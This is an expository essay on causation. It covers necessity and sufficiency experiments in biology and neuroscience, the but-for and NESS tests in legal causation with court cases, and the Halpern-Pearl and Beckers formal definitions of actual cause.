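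The study also traced how the neurons produce sound. They act directly on a muscle that tenses the vocal folds, and indirectly on an abdominal muscle that pushes air out. The indirect route takes about 12 milliseconds longer, so the folds are closed and tense before the air pressure builds. The two tests alone could not have revealed this sequence.

In other studies, "necessary" and "sufficient" describe weaker results. Fly larvae contract when they are cold, and *Neural substrates of cold nociception in Drosophila larva* describes one type of sensory neuron as "necessary and sufficient" for this response in a section heading. Silencing those neurons significantly reduced the contractions, but so did silencing a second type. "Necessary" here means that the response is weaker when the neurons are silenced.

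Stimulating a neuron may likewise change behaviour only on average. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, researchers put a light-sensitive channel into a type of steering neuron, on one side in 16 flies and on both sides in 17 control flies. They then shone a light on each walking fly for half a second at a time. The one-sided flies' average turning speed fell outside the 95% range they got by randomly labelling the control flies "left" or "right". This is good evidence that the neuron influences steering, but not that activating it guarantees a turn.

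### What removal can hide

Suppose a process occurs in a tissue if and only if gene C is active along with gene A, gene B, or both.

| Active at the start | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | delete A | the process continues |
| A, B and C | delete A and B | the process stops |
| A, B and C | delete C | the process stops |
| C only | switch on A | the process starts |
| none | switch on A | nothing happens |
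| A only | switch on C | the process starts |

If either of two genes, A and B, can perform a function alone, a researcher who deletes only A will find that it is not necessary, although A may provide half of that function in every normal cell. The researcher can detect A's contribution by deleting both genes, but only if they know about B.

A backup can form after the factor is removed. In *Complete muscle denervation triggers compensatory sprouting of a bystander tonic motor neuron*, researchers killed several of the nerve cells that drive a fly larva's muscles. A neighbouring nerve cell then grew new branches and connected to the muscles those cells had supplied. The researchers used temperature to control the killing. In larvae raised at 29°C the cells died and the neighbour sprouted, and at 24°C neither happened.

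Animals often take days or weeks to recover from brain surgery, which gives other cells time to compensate. Anderson and Sternberg cite comparisons in which quick, reversible silencing of a brain structure changed behaviour, although destroying the same structure did not. They conclude that a lesion without effect shows only that the structure is not essential, not that it contributes nothing. For example, several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without the dentate gyrus, part of a brain region involved in memory. But *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that anyone relying on those studies might have overlooked that stimulating the dentate gyrus is sufficient for retrieval.

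Removing a factor can also have an effect for a reason unrelated to the role being tested. An animal that has lost the neurons controlling its legs may stop fighting, but that does not make them aggression neurons. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* (Bernard, 2020) describes a study in which more cells died after a brain injury if a certain gene was missing. The study concluded that the gene's protein protects the brain, but it had only compared injured brains with and without the gene. The gene's absence might have weakened the cells in some general way, and the comparison does not show that extra protein would save any cells.

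Adding a factor can help show what kind of role it plays. Anderson and Sternberg compare a car's petrol with its accelerator pedal. A car stops without petrol, but it goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank, whereas pressing harder on the pedal makes it go faster. Biologists call a factor like petrol "permissive" and one like the pedal "instructive". Removing either one stops the car from running, so only a gain-of-function experiment, which adds or increases the factor, can tell them apart.

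### What addition takes for granted

In the table, switching on A starts the process only where C is already active. C would count as sufficient in a tissue that has A, and as having no effect in a tissue that has neither A nor B. The experiment therefore establishes sufficiency in a particular background. Both genes are at least INUS conditions, and the tissue supplies the other conditions in the cluster.

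The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay makes the same point about behaviour in *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, published in The Transmitter. No group of brain cells is sufficient for a mouse's cry, because the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Other conditions are less obvious. Certain brain chemicals can drastically change how a circuit works, and experimenters seldom know what state they have left the downstream circuits in. Another laboratory with a slightly different set-up may therefore stimulate the same cells and get a different result.

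Artificial stimulation can also differ from anything that happens naturally. *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* reports that flies showed aversion when light activated neurons associated with reward. The researchers suspected an artefact, but the aversion remained when they tried much weaker light and pulses instead of a steady beam. However, natural stimuli may never activate all of these neurons at once, as the light did.

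If the cells in a population have different functions, the cells responsible for the effect of stimulation may not be the ones whose loss abolishes the behaviour. The Salk Institute's *Listening to one neuron in the brain's orchestra* (2026) describes a group of fly neurons that researchers had largely treated as a single system. Using genetic tools to target each subtype separately, researchers found that subtypes can have opposing effects and that some suppress aggression. *Production of Mouse Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Distress Calls* found that social calls and distress calls recruit largely different neurons in the mouse brainstem region that controls calling.

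### The dispute over the phrase

About 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience use the phrase "necessary and sufficient", according to the *Nature* editorial *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). The editorial discussed *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary* (Yoshihara and Yoshihara, 2018), which argues that biologists misuse the phrase. In logic, both words relate the same two conditions. In biology, the paper argues, they relate different ones. For *eyeless*, "necessary" refers to the eye on the head, while "sufficient" refers to eye tissue on a wing.

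They also claim that the phrase has led neuroscientists to dismiss the Mauthner cell and other important neurons for failing a test that almost nothing passes, and that it can make a study with little meaning look rigorous. They recommend using "indispensable and inducing" instead or, preferably, stating in full what the experiment did and did not show.

Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, not as a definition. No biologist who calls a gene sufficient thinks it would work in a test tube of water. But Anderson and Sternberg accept the point about populations. Even with the single pair of neurons that controls feeding in flies, activating one may be enough to start feeding, while preventing feeding may require silencing both. They suggest writing that such neurons are "necessary and also sufficient, as a population".

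The reply answers the charge of bad logic, since two experiments can have different results without contradiction. It is a weaker answer to the charge of harm. Kupfermann and Weiss did offer their criterion as a definition, and the Mauthner cell failed to meet it because the fish had another way to escape.

Gomez-Marin makes a more radical criticism in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*. He traces the method to Galileo's definition of a cause, and calls the results only "relatively sufficient" and "contingent necessary" because they depend on the conditions of the experiment. On his view, a neuroscientist who can make a cat chase a mouse, or stop it, by switching a circuit on and off has learned which intervention is enough to start or stop the chase, but not how or why cats chase mice. Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour, as *Neuroscience needs behavior* (2017)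 points out, so finding one circuit that drives a behaviour does not show how it usually arises.

Anderson and Sternberg agree that the tests are only a first step, but they consider it a critical one. Biologists who only observe cells find many things that change together, and most of them may be side effects. Cancer researchers spent decades studying changes in the membranes and internal skeletons of cells before genetic tests identified the genes that make cells cancerous. Body clock researchers spent years on proteins whose daily rise and fall only reflects the clock, until Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer found mutations in a gene that is part of it.

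This defence is convincing for a modest claim. If nothing else relevant changed, a positive result in either experiment shows that the factor is at least part of a sufficient combination. Removal shows that the factor mattered in the normal animal, and addition shows that it can drive the process under the test conditions, but neither experiment identifies the other factors in the combination.

Neuroscientists still use the disputed terms "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe their work. *Connectomes*, a review of wiring diagrams of the brain, describes a computer model of a whole fly brain in which researchers silence neurons to test their necessity and activate them to test their sufficiency. They have confirmed some of the model's predictions in living flies. Researchers could also use such a model to vary the background, repeating each test with different sets of other neurons switched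 off. Doing this in living flies would take an enormous number of experiments.

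## When several causes are each enough: the but-for and NESS tests in law

A biologist who suspects that either of two genes can do a job alone can delete both and see what happens, but a court cannot repeat an accident with something left out. It usually applies the but-for test, which asks whether the injury would have happened without what the defendant did. This test works well when only one set of conditions present could have produced the injury, but not when two sets could have.

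### Two fires and a desert traveller

Suppose two careless campers each start a fire. The fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed by itself. If one camper had put his fire out, the other fire would still have burned the house down, so each fire fails the but-for test. The test therefore implies that neither fire caused the damage, which is as hard to accept as the result that neither rifleman in the firing squad caused the prisoner's death. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination. Two or more events contribute to an effect, and each would have been enough by itself to bring it about.

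The but-for test also fails in preemption, where one event brings about an effect before another event can. Pearl takes an example from Patrick Suppes in which a desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons the water in his canteen. The other, who doesn't know about the poison, shoots the canteen, the water drains out, and the traveller dies of thirst. Without the shot he would have died from the poison, and without the poison he would still have died of thirst, so neither enemy's act passes the test. But the two acts differ causally, because the traveller never drank any poison.

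Some defenders of the but-for test describe the injury in more detail. Without the shot, they say, the traveller would not have died of thirst, and without the first fire the house would have left a different pattern of debris. The law professors Richard Wright and Ingeborg Puppe object in *Causation: Linguistic, Philosophical, Legal and Economic* (2016) that we put thirst into the description only because we already know that thirst killed him. The same method could make anything a cause. If we describe the injury as the death of a man wearing a hat, the hat becomes necessary for it.

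Adding only the time of death is less arbitrary, since killing someone normally means shortening their life. But if thirst kills the traveller when the poison would have, or later, the shot did not shorten his life.

Another repair, used by German lawyers, is to remove the competing causes together. Under their formula, several conditions are all causes if removing any one of them would not prevent the effect but removing all of them would. This gives the right answer for the two fires. However, it also counts a bystander's cough as a cause, since removing the cough alone would not save the house but removing the cough and both fires would. We can exclude the cough by considering only the smallest group whose removal would prevent the effect. But in the desert case that group consists of the poison and the shot, so the formula still counts the poisoner as a cause of a death from thirst.

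### Lewis's chains

David Lewis held that an effect need not depend directly on its cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that C causes E if a causal chain leads from C to E, meaning a series of actual events in which each depends on the one before.

In the desert, a chain leads from the shot to the death:

1. If nobody had shot the canteen, the traveller would have had something to drink and would not have become dehydrated.
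2. If he had not become dehydrated, he would not have died.

The second step holds because Lewis keeps the past fixed when he evaluates such statements. By the time the traveller becomes dehydrated, the water has already run into the sand, so we imagine him staying hydrated without drinking the poisoned water. No chain leads from the poisoning to the death, because the poison could have killed him only if he had drunk it.

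Pearl objects that Lewis's repair is ad hoc. Courts use causation to decide whether a defendant is guilty, and Lewis does not explain why a chain of dependent steps should settle that question when the injury does not depend on what the defendant did. In Pearl's example, two switches are both on and either is enough to light a lamp. If the first switch also disconnects the second, a chain leads to the light from the first switch alone, as it should. But the repair fails for overdetermination, where the switches are wired alike. People regard both as causes, yet no chain leads to the light from either.

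Lewis set overdetermination aside because he thought people have no firm opinion about it. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone except Lewis has one, and treats each of the competing conditions as a cause. They also point out that Lewis's chains of dependence fail in some cases of preemption. Suppose a victim has swallowed a slow poison with no antidote, and someone beheads her before it acts. If any step between the axe and her death had failed, the poison would still have killed her, so her death does not depend on any of those steps, unless we count a death a few hours later as a different event.

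Pearl's own treatment of the desert shows what any repair needs. The traveller dies if there is a shot or if there is poison, and this rule treats the two acts exactly alike. The probability of necessity (PN) is 0 for both, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1 for both if we ignore the chance of rescue. To tell them apart, Pearl needs equations for what happens in between:

- The traveller takes in poison if the water is poisoned and either nobody shoots the canteen or he drinks before the shot.
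- He becomes dehydrated if someone shoots the canteen and either he first needs a drink after the shot or the water is not poisoned. (Pearl assumes that some clean water before the shot would not save him.)
- He dies if he takes in poison or becomes dehydrated.

Suppose a doctor finds signs of dehydration in the body. Pearl revises PS for this finding, as he did for the bullet in the prisoner's leg. PS stays at 1 for the shot and drops to 0 for the poison. If the doctor finds cyanide instead, the values reverse. In the actual story these results agree with Lewis's chains, but Pearl leaves open whether the two methods always agree. The calculation also doesn't help with the two fires, where PS is 1 for each fire and there is no hidden step for a finding to reveal.

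### Necessary for a set, not for the effect

Lawyers found a different solution before philosophers did. In 1931 the German jurist Karl Engisch argued that the but-for test cannot be the only test of causation, and that causation depends on whether laws of nature connect the act to the outcome. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré explained that a condition can be necessary to a set of jointly sufficient conditions without being necessary for the effect. In their words, "it is necessary because it is required to complete this set." Wright developed the idea in 1985 and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Puppe had reached much the same view in 1980 without knowing of Hart and Honoré's work.

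Under the NESS test, C is a cause of E if C belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for E but would not have been sufficient without C. This closely resembles Mackie's INUS condition, and Mackie knew Hart and Honoré's work. Wright and Puppe distinguish three strengths of necessity, and whether one of the merged fires counts as necessary depends on which strength is used.

| Kind of necessity | What it requires | Is the first fire necessary? |
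|---|---|---|
| Strict | The effect never occurs without the condition | No, since houses also burn in other ways |
| Strong (the but-for test) | The effect would not have occurred on this occasion without the condition | No, because of the second fire |
| Weak (the NESS test) | Some sufficient set of actual conditions would not be sufficient without it | Yes |

To apply the test, we list the sets that might have produced the effect and check whether every member was actually present.

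| Set | Complete? |
|---|---|
| First fire, with a house to burn, oxygen, fuel along the path, a wind towards the house and no rain | Yes |
| Second fire, with the same other conditions | Yes |
| Shot canteen, no other water, a traveller who needs to drink | Yes |
| Poisoned water, a traveller who drinks it, no antidote | No, because he did not drink it |

Each fire is necessary to make its own set sufficient, so both are causes. In the desert only the set with the shot is complete, so the shot caused the death and the poison did not. If the first fire had burned the house down before the second arrived, the second fire's set would have lacked a house to burn, so only the first would have been a cause. When only one set is complete, removing any necessary member of it prevents the effect, so the NESS and but-for tests agree.

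The NESS test also covers cases in which no single cause is enough. Suppose a committee needs two votes to approve a harmful product and all three members vote for it. No vote is necessary, because the other two would pass the motion, and no vote is sufficient alone. But any two votes form a sufficient set, which would no longer be sufficient if either were removed. Each vote belongs to such a pair, so each is a cause.

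Unequal contributions are harder. In an example of Wright's, one factory discharges 15 units of waste, another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. The first factory's waste was both necessary and sufficient for the injury, and the second factory's was neither. Wright argues that the second factory's waste was still a cause. Any set of conditions that includes the first factory's full 15 units is sufficient without it, but a set can instead include only the fact that the first factory discharged at least 1 unit, which is true if it discharged 15. That fact and the second factory's 13 units together guarantee 14 units, and the fact alone does not.

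Puppe rejects this step. She accepts "at least" descriptions in the laws themselves but not as replacements for the full description of what actually happened, so for her the 13 units are not a cause when another factory's discharge was already enough. Wright has a good argument, because the polluted water contains 28 units and nothing distinguishes the units that did the damage from the rest. But by his reasoning, a single drop from a third factory is also a cause. He accepts this and would excuse the third factory because its share was trivial, which is a judgement about responsibility, not causation.

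### What "sufficient" means

The table of sets relies on the assumption that the poison's set was incomplete because the traveller did not drink. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that the NESS test gives no basis for such judgements, because nobody has defined "sufficient". In an example he adapts from Wright, Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but before the poison acts, Sharon shoots Victoria, who dies at once. "Paula poisoned the tea" and "Victoria drank it" are both true, and together they seem sufficient for her death. Drinking the tea would not be sufficient without the poisoning, so the NESS test seems to make Paula's poisoning a cause, even though Sharon's shot killed Victoria.

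Wright had answered that the set also needs the condition that Victoria was alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern does not see how this helps. If Victoria was alive at that time, the poison killed her, and if she was not, she was already dead. She dies in both cases, so the two original conditions guarantee her death without the third. If we add conditions, it is also hard to know where to stop, since some people may be immune to the poison and there may be an antidote.

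In his fuller reply of 2011, Wright distinguishes two kinds of sufficiency. A set is lawfully sufficient if the effect follows from it by any chain of reasoning that uses the laws of nature. It is causally sufficient only if it meets every condition in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the effect. A causal law runs only from conditions to the result they immediately produce, and it contains no unnecessary conditions. Halpern's either-or argument shows that drinking the poison was lawfully sufficient for Victoria's death, but it was not causally sufficient, because the law of death by poisoning requires the victim to be alive when the poison acts. The same distinction excludes the Manchester hooters, which pass the plain NESS test as a cause of the London workers' leaving. One can infer the workers' departure from the hooters, but no causal law runs from the hooters to the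 departure.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern replies that "causal law" is also undefined, and so is the requirement that the law be "relevant". His example is a patient with a heart ailment who dies after taking a new drug. Whether the drug was a cause depends on whether it was enough to kill this patient, given everything else about him, and the NESS test seems to presuppose the answer. The complaint about definitions is fair, but the drug example is weaker, because anyone who builds a causal model of the patient also has to know what the drug does before writing the equation. The model only makes the assumption explicit, so that others can dispute it.

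Halpern also proposed a repair. He calls a set strongly sufficient if it guarantees the effect even when we hold any other actual facts fixed. In the example, Victoria did not die of the poison when it would have acted. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Sharon never fired, the poisoned tea no longer leads to Victoria's death. The poisoning is therefore not strongly sufficient, while Sharon's shot is. The repair works only if the model has a variable for whether the poison killed her, because otherwise there is no such fact to hold fixed.

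### Beckers's formal version

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, points out that a structural equation plays much the same role as one of Wright's causal laws, since both state what follows from a set of conditions and both run in one direction. He uses this similarity to define the NESS test in two stages.

C is a direct NESS-cause of E if there is a set of actual values, including C, such that

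1. the equation for E gives E whenever the variables in the set have those values, whatever values the other variables in the model take, and
2. this is no longer true if we remove C from the set.

C is a NESS-cause of E if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from C to E.

In the equation for the merged fires, the house burns if the first fire or the second fire reaches it. The set containing only the first fire satisfies condition 1, and the empty set does not, because the house survives if neither fire comes. So the first fire is a direct NESS-cause, and so is the second.

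We can apply the same definition to Pearl's equations for the desert. The traveller dies if he takes in poison or becomes dehydrated. He became dehydrated, which is enough by itself, so dehydration is a direct cause of his death. He became dehydrated because someone shot the canteen before he needed to drink. Without the shot, the equation does not give dehydration, so the shot is a direct cause of it. A chain of direct causes therefore links the shot to the death. No such chain links the poison to the death, because the traveller never took it in.

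Beckers's chains resemble Lewis's, but each event must be a necessary element of a set sufficient for the next, where Lewis requires the next event to depend on it. Under Beckers's requirement, each of the two fires therefore also qualifies as a cause.

Condition 1 concerns a single equation, which matters in an example from Beckers. A trainee assassin's supervisor will shoot the victim if the trainee does not. Suppose the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots. The victim would have lived if the supervisor had not fired, so her shot is plainly a cause, but on Halpern's version it is not. Somebody always shoots in this model, so the victim's death is guaranteed without any conditions, and the supervisor's shot cannot be necessary for that guarantee. Beckers avoids this result by using only the equation for the death, under which the victim dies if the trainee or the supervisor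 shoots and survives if neither does.

The definition has the awkward result that the trainee helps to kill the victim by not shooting him, because his failure to shoot directly causes the supervisor's shot, which directly causes the death. Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual requirement. Besides causing E along some path of intermediate variables, C must have an alternative that would not have caused E along the same path or part of it. If the trainee shoots, he kills the victim directly. Had he not shot, the death would have come about through the supervisor, which is a different path, so his shot is a cause. If he does not shoot, the path to the death runs through the supervisor. Shooting would have caused the death directly, without adding any variable to that path, so his failure to shoot is no longer a cause.

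Wright opposes counterfactual analyses, so he would not welcome this addition. In his view, the but-for question distracts from how the injury actually came about, and the answer is often guesswork. If a driver had not been going ten miles an hour over the limit, he might have been driving at the limit, well below it, or not driving at all. This is a good objection to defining causation entirely in terms of counterfactuals. But Beckers proves that whenever an effect depends on something, that thing is also a NESS-cause of it, so the but-for test is still a reliable way to find causes, though not to rule them out.

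### What courts do

Courts have seldom let both fire-setters escape liability. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railway's fire had joined others, and a Minnesota court upheld the railway's liability because its fire was a "material element" in the destruction. Wright and Puppe note that lawyers cite the case as an example of fires that were each enough to cause the destruction, although nobody had proved that and probably nobody could have. Many courts use similar phrases, such as "substantial factor" and "material contribution". Wright and Puppe object that these phrases only restate the question, and that the adjectives confuse whether something was a cause with how much it mattered.

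The American Law Institute publishes summaries of the law, called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its first two Restatements of tort law used a "substantial factor" test. The third, published in 2010, makes the but-for test the general rule in section 26 and adds an exception in section 27. Under that exception, if several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, each counts as a cause. So we judge each fire as if the other had not occurred.

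Wright and Puppe criticise the method of ignoring competing causes because it gives no guidance about preemption. If we ignore the shot in the desert, the poisoning becomes a but-for cause, and if we ignore the poisoning, the shot does. We must already know which was the actual cause. They also think that the wording of section 27 falls short of the NESS test, which its official comments explain. The three committee votes illustrate the gap, since no single vote would have been enough alone. The NESS test itself remains disputed. In *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, Wright recalls that Jane Stapleton, another leading writer on legal causation, agreed with him until recently that courts need the NESS analysis.

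The U.S. Supreme Court required the but-for test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Federal law imposes a minimum sentence of 20 years on anyone who illegally distributes certain drugs if "death or serious bodily injury results from the use of such substance". Joshua Banka died in 2010 after taking several drugs, including heroin that Marcus Burrage had sold him. Medical experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The trial judge told the jury that the heroin only had to be a contributing cause, and sentenced Burrage to 20 years.

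All nine justices voted to reverse. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Burrage could not receive the longer sentence unless the heroin was a but-for cause of the death, "at least" where it was not an independently sufficient cause. In reply to policy arguments, the Court said that its role was to apply the statute as written. Justice Samuel Alito (2014) emphasised later that year that the rule does not require a drug to act alone, in the case of a doctor serving four life sentences for deaths linked to his prescriptions. A drug that combines with other factors is still a but-for cause if those factors would not have killed the patient without it.

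The words "at least" leave open the case in which a victim takes doses from two dealers and either dose alone would have been fatal. But the ruling settles the case in which three dealers each supply one dose and any two doses are fatal. None of the doses is necessary or independently sufficient, so no dealer faces the longer sentence, although each dose is a cause on the NESS test. Wright and Puppe list *Burrage* among the decisions that wrongly deny causation. The but-for test does give the wrong account of what killed such a victim. But the Court was deciding when a 20-year minimum sentence applies, and there are reasons to want a strict condition for that sentence that have nothing to do with the nature of causes.

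The same Court was more flexible a few months later in *Paroline v. United States*, which concerned compensation for a woman who had suffered sexual abuse as a child and knew that thousands of strangers possessed images of it. No single possessor was necessary or sufficient for her distress. According to Wright and Puppe, the Court called the alternatives to the but-for test "a kind of legal fiction", but it still treated each possessor as a cause of her losses.

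The UK Supreme Court went further in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021). Many businesses had insurance against losses from an outbreak of disease within a certain distance, often 25 miles. The government closed businesses across the country in March 2020 because of all the COVID-19 cases taken together. The insurers argued that the cases near a particular business had not caused its loss, because the government would have closed it even without them. The judges compared this to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No one person's effort is necessary or sufficient, but each helps to destroy the bus. They held that every case that had occurred by the time of the closures was an equally effective cause of them.

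The NESS test gives the same result, because the cases near any one business belonged to many sets that were just large enough to prompt the closures. But the judges were deciding what kind of causal link the insurance policies required, so the ruling does not replace the but-for test in ordinary negligence claims.

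## Definitions of actual cause in causal models

In Pearl's example of a lamp with two switches, both are on and either alone would light it, but switch 1 also disconnects switch 2. All the current therefore flows through switch 1, and most people would say switch 2 is doing nothing.

PN and PS, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, cannot identify the actual cause by themselves. As with the shot and the poison in the desert, PN is 0 and PS is 1 for both switches, because these probabilities depend only on which settings light the lamp, and in that respect the switches are exactly alike. They differ in the wiring, which we can describe with a causal model:

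- Current flows through switch 1 if and only if switch 1 is on.
- Current flows through switch 2 if and only if switch 2 is on and no current flows through switch 1.
- The lamp is lit if and only if current flows through switch 1 or switch 2.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that defining actual causes with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the model's equations describe what would happen under any intervention, whatever actually happened. We can't tell from the lamp's equation alone whether the lamp is lit now or which switch lit it. To identify the actual cause, we have to apply a definition to both the equations and the facts of the case.

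Pearl's first definition, from 1998, applied the but-for test to a slightly altered model. For example, if the two switches were wired alike, each would be a cause, because turning it off would put out the lamp if the other were disconnected. The rules for altering the model were complicated, and Pearl and Joseph Halpern soon replaced them.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl published definitions of actual cause in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern published a third version alone in 2015. All three require that the cause and the effect both occurred, that the effect depends on the cause once we fix some other variables, and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. They differ in the values we may fix those other variables to.

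Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, describe the 2015 version as the simplest to state. Let X be one or more variables with the actual values x, and let E be the effect. Then X = x is an actual cause of E if

1. X = x and E both actually occurred;
2. there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that E would not occur if we set X to x′ and held every variable in W at its actual value; and
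3. no smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. Without a limit on this, we could make Billy's rock a cause of the broken bottle by imagining that Suzy's rock missed. The 2001 version therefore requires that the effect still occur when the cause is in place and W has its new values, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

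Halpern and Pearl found this limit too weak. Suppose Luke loads Dan's gun, Dan does not shoot, and Anna kills a prisoner with her own gun. If Dan had shot and Anna had not, the death would have depended on Luke's loading the gun, so the 2001 version makes Luke's action a cause. The 2005 version adds that the effect must still occur if we change only some of the variables in W. If we change only Anna's action, Dan still does not shoot and the prisoner lives, so Luke's action is no longer a cause.

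The 2015 version needs no such limit, because setting variables to their actual values while the cause is in place changes nothing, and the effect must still occur.

### Suzy's rock and Billy's rock

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. The standard model has the same structure as the lamp:

- Suzy's rock hits the bottle if and only if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits the intact bottle if and only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
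- The bottle shatters if and only if Suzy's rock or Billy's rock hits it.

| Change | Held at its actual value | Suzy's rock | Billy's rock | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | hits | misses | shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | nothing | not thrown | hits | shatters |
| Suzy does not throw | Billy's rock misses | not thrown | misses | stays whole |
| Billy does not throw | nothing | hits | not thrown | shatters |
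| Billy does not throw | Suzy's rock hits | hits | not thrown | shatters |

Neither throw passes the but-for test. But Billy's rock missed, and if we hold that fixed, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock hit, and the bottle shatters whenever her rock hits. His throw is not part of a larger cause either. Any group of changes that saves the bottle must stop Suzy's rock, and stopping it is enough once we hold Billy's miss fixed, so changing Billy's throw is unnecessary. By the same steps, switch 1 is a cause of the light and switch 2 is not.

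The 2001 version gives the same verdicts, though Hitchcock shows that Billy's case takes more work. If we suppose that Suzy's rock missed, the shattering does depend on Billy's throw. But the definition also requires that the bottle still shatter when we return the other variables to their actual values. Billy's rock actually missed, and if both rocks miss, the bottle stays whole, so the definition rules out this supposition.

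Holding Billy's miss fixed means imagining that Suzy never threw and that Billy's accurate rock missed anyway. Halpern and Pass admit that this seems ad hoc at first, but defend it as a way to isolate one route from cause to effect. Suppose that a loan applicant's gender affects a bank's decision both through salary and through the bank's view of the applicant's reliability. To find the effect through salary alone, we hold the bank's view fixed and change gender. Holding Billy's miss fixed likewise isolates the route from Suzy's throw through her own rock.

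### Lightning and a match

Lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns. Let L, M and F be 1 if there is lightning, a match and a fire respectively, and 0 if not. Halpern and Hitchcock consider two possible equations for the fire.

If the fire needs both the lightning and the match because the wood is damp, then F = min(L, M). There would have been no fire if either had been absent, so each is a but-for cause and therefore an actual cause by itself.

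If lightning (L) or a dropped match (M) is enough by itself to start a forest fire (F), then F = max(L, M), and when both occur, neither passes the but-for test. Under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the lightning alone is still not a cause, because if we hold fixed that the match fell, the forest burns with or without the lightning. If we remove both, there is no fire, so the lightning and the match together are one cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern suggests treating a part of a cause as a cause, which gives the usual verdict that the lightning and the match are both causes. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each is a cause by itself, because we may imagine that the match did not fall, and then the fire depends on the lightning.

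For cases like this, the 2015 version amounts to the German lawyers' formula, which picks out the smallest group of conditions whose removal would have prevented the effect. The formula wrongly made the poisoner a cause of the desert traveller's death, but the 2015 version does not. If we hold fixed that the traveller took in no poison, his death depends on the shot alone, so the poison is superfluous.

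In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) apply all three versions to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how failed parts combine to make a system fail. Their example is a lock in Utrecht that opens to let migrating fish through. The public can watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see fish, and the lock's operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act.

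Suppose all three fail at once. The smallest groups of failures sufficient to keep the lock shut are the electricity failure alone, and the failures of the public and the operator together. The 2015 version instead groups failures by what we would have to undo to open the lock. We would have to restore the electricity and get either the public or the operator to act, so the causes are the electricity failure with the public's failure, and the electricity failure with the operator's. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, every member of every smallest sufficient group that actually occurred is a cause by itself.

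### Beckers's twelve definitions

Pearl began with the idea behind the NESS test, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, and hoped to make it precise with causal models. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, objects that the later definitions moved away from this idea as they were revised one counterexample at a time. Halpern has described the extra requirement in the 2001 and 2005 versions as a test of sufficiency, but the conditions it tests need not have occurred, so they cannot be the sufficient set that the cause belonged to.

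Beckers returns to the original idea and asks what "sufficient" could mean in a causal model. He distinguishes three strengths:

- A set of conditions is weakly sufficient for an effect if the effect occurs when we set those conditions and leave every other variable alone.
- It is directly sufficient if the effect occurs whatever values we give to all the other variables.
- It is strongly sufficient if it is directly sufficient for some intermediate events, which are directly sufficient for others, and so on until the effect.

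Suzy's throw is strongly sufficient for the shattering because it guarantees that her rock hits, and the hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. It is not directly sufficient, because we could intervene to stop the rock in the air. Billy's throw is only weakly sufficient. The bottle always shatters if he throws, but his throw does not guarantee that his rock hits.

Each kind of sufficiency can hold for all values of the background variables or only for their actual values, which gives six senses of sufficiency. Necessity has two senses. In the "contrastive" sense, C is necessary to the set if replacing C with some alternative makes the set insufficient. In the "minimal" sense, C is necessary if the set is insufficient without C. Combining each sense of sufficiency with each sense of necessity gives twelve definitions of actual cause.

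A definition that combines contrastive necessity with weak sufficiency for the actual background values is equivalent to the 2015 version. Conditions that actually held are always weakly sufficient for what actually happened, so the only substantial requirement is condition 2 of that version: some alternative to the cause, with the other conditions held fixed, would not have produced the effect. Beckers shows that neither the 2001 nor the 2005 version is equivalent to any of the twelve definitions.

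One of the twelve definitions can never be satisfied, and several of the others are equivalent, which leaves the 2015 version and five rivals. Beckers rejects four of the rivals.

| Sufficiency | Necessity | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| direct | either sense | Only the last step before an effect can be a cause, so Suzy's throw does not cause the shattering |
| weak, for all backgrounds | minimal | Some but-for causes do not count |
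| weak, for all backgrounds | contrastive | Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering |
| strong | minimal | Sending a train down one of two tracks to the same station counts as a cause of its arrival |

Beckers prefers a definition that combines strong sufficiency with contrastive necessity. C is a cause of E if some set of actual conditions that includes C is strongly sufficient for E along a chain of events, and replacing C with some alternative would leave the set not strongly sufficient for E along that chain or any part of it. C may consist of several events, as long as none is superfluous. This definition is related to his counterfactual NESS definition but is more elaborate. Both compare what the cause and its alternative would do along the same path.

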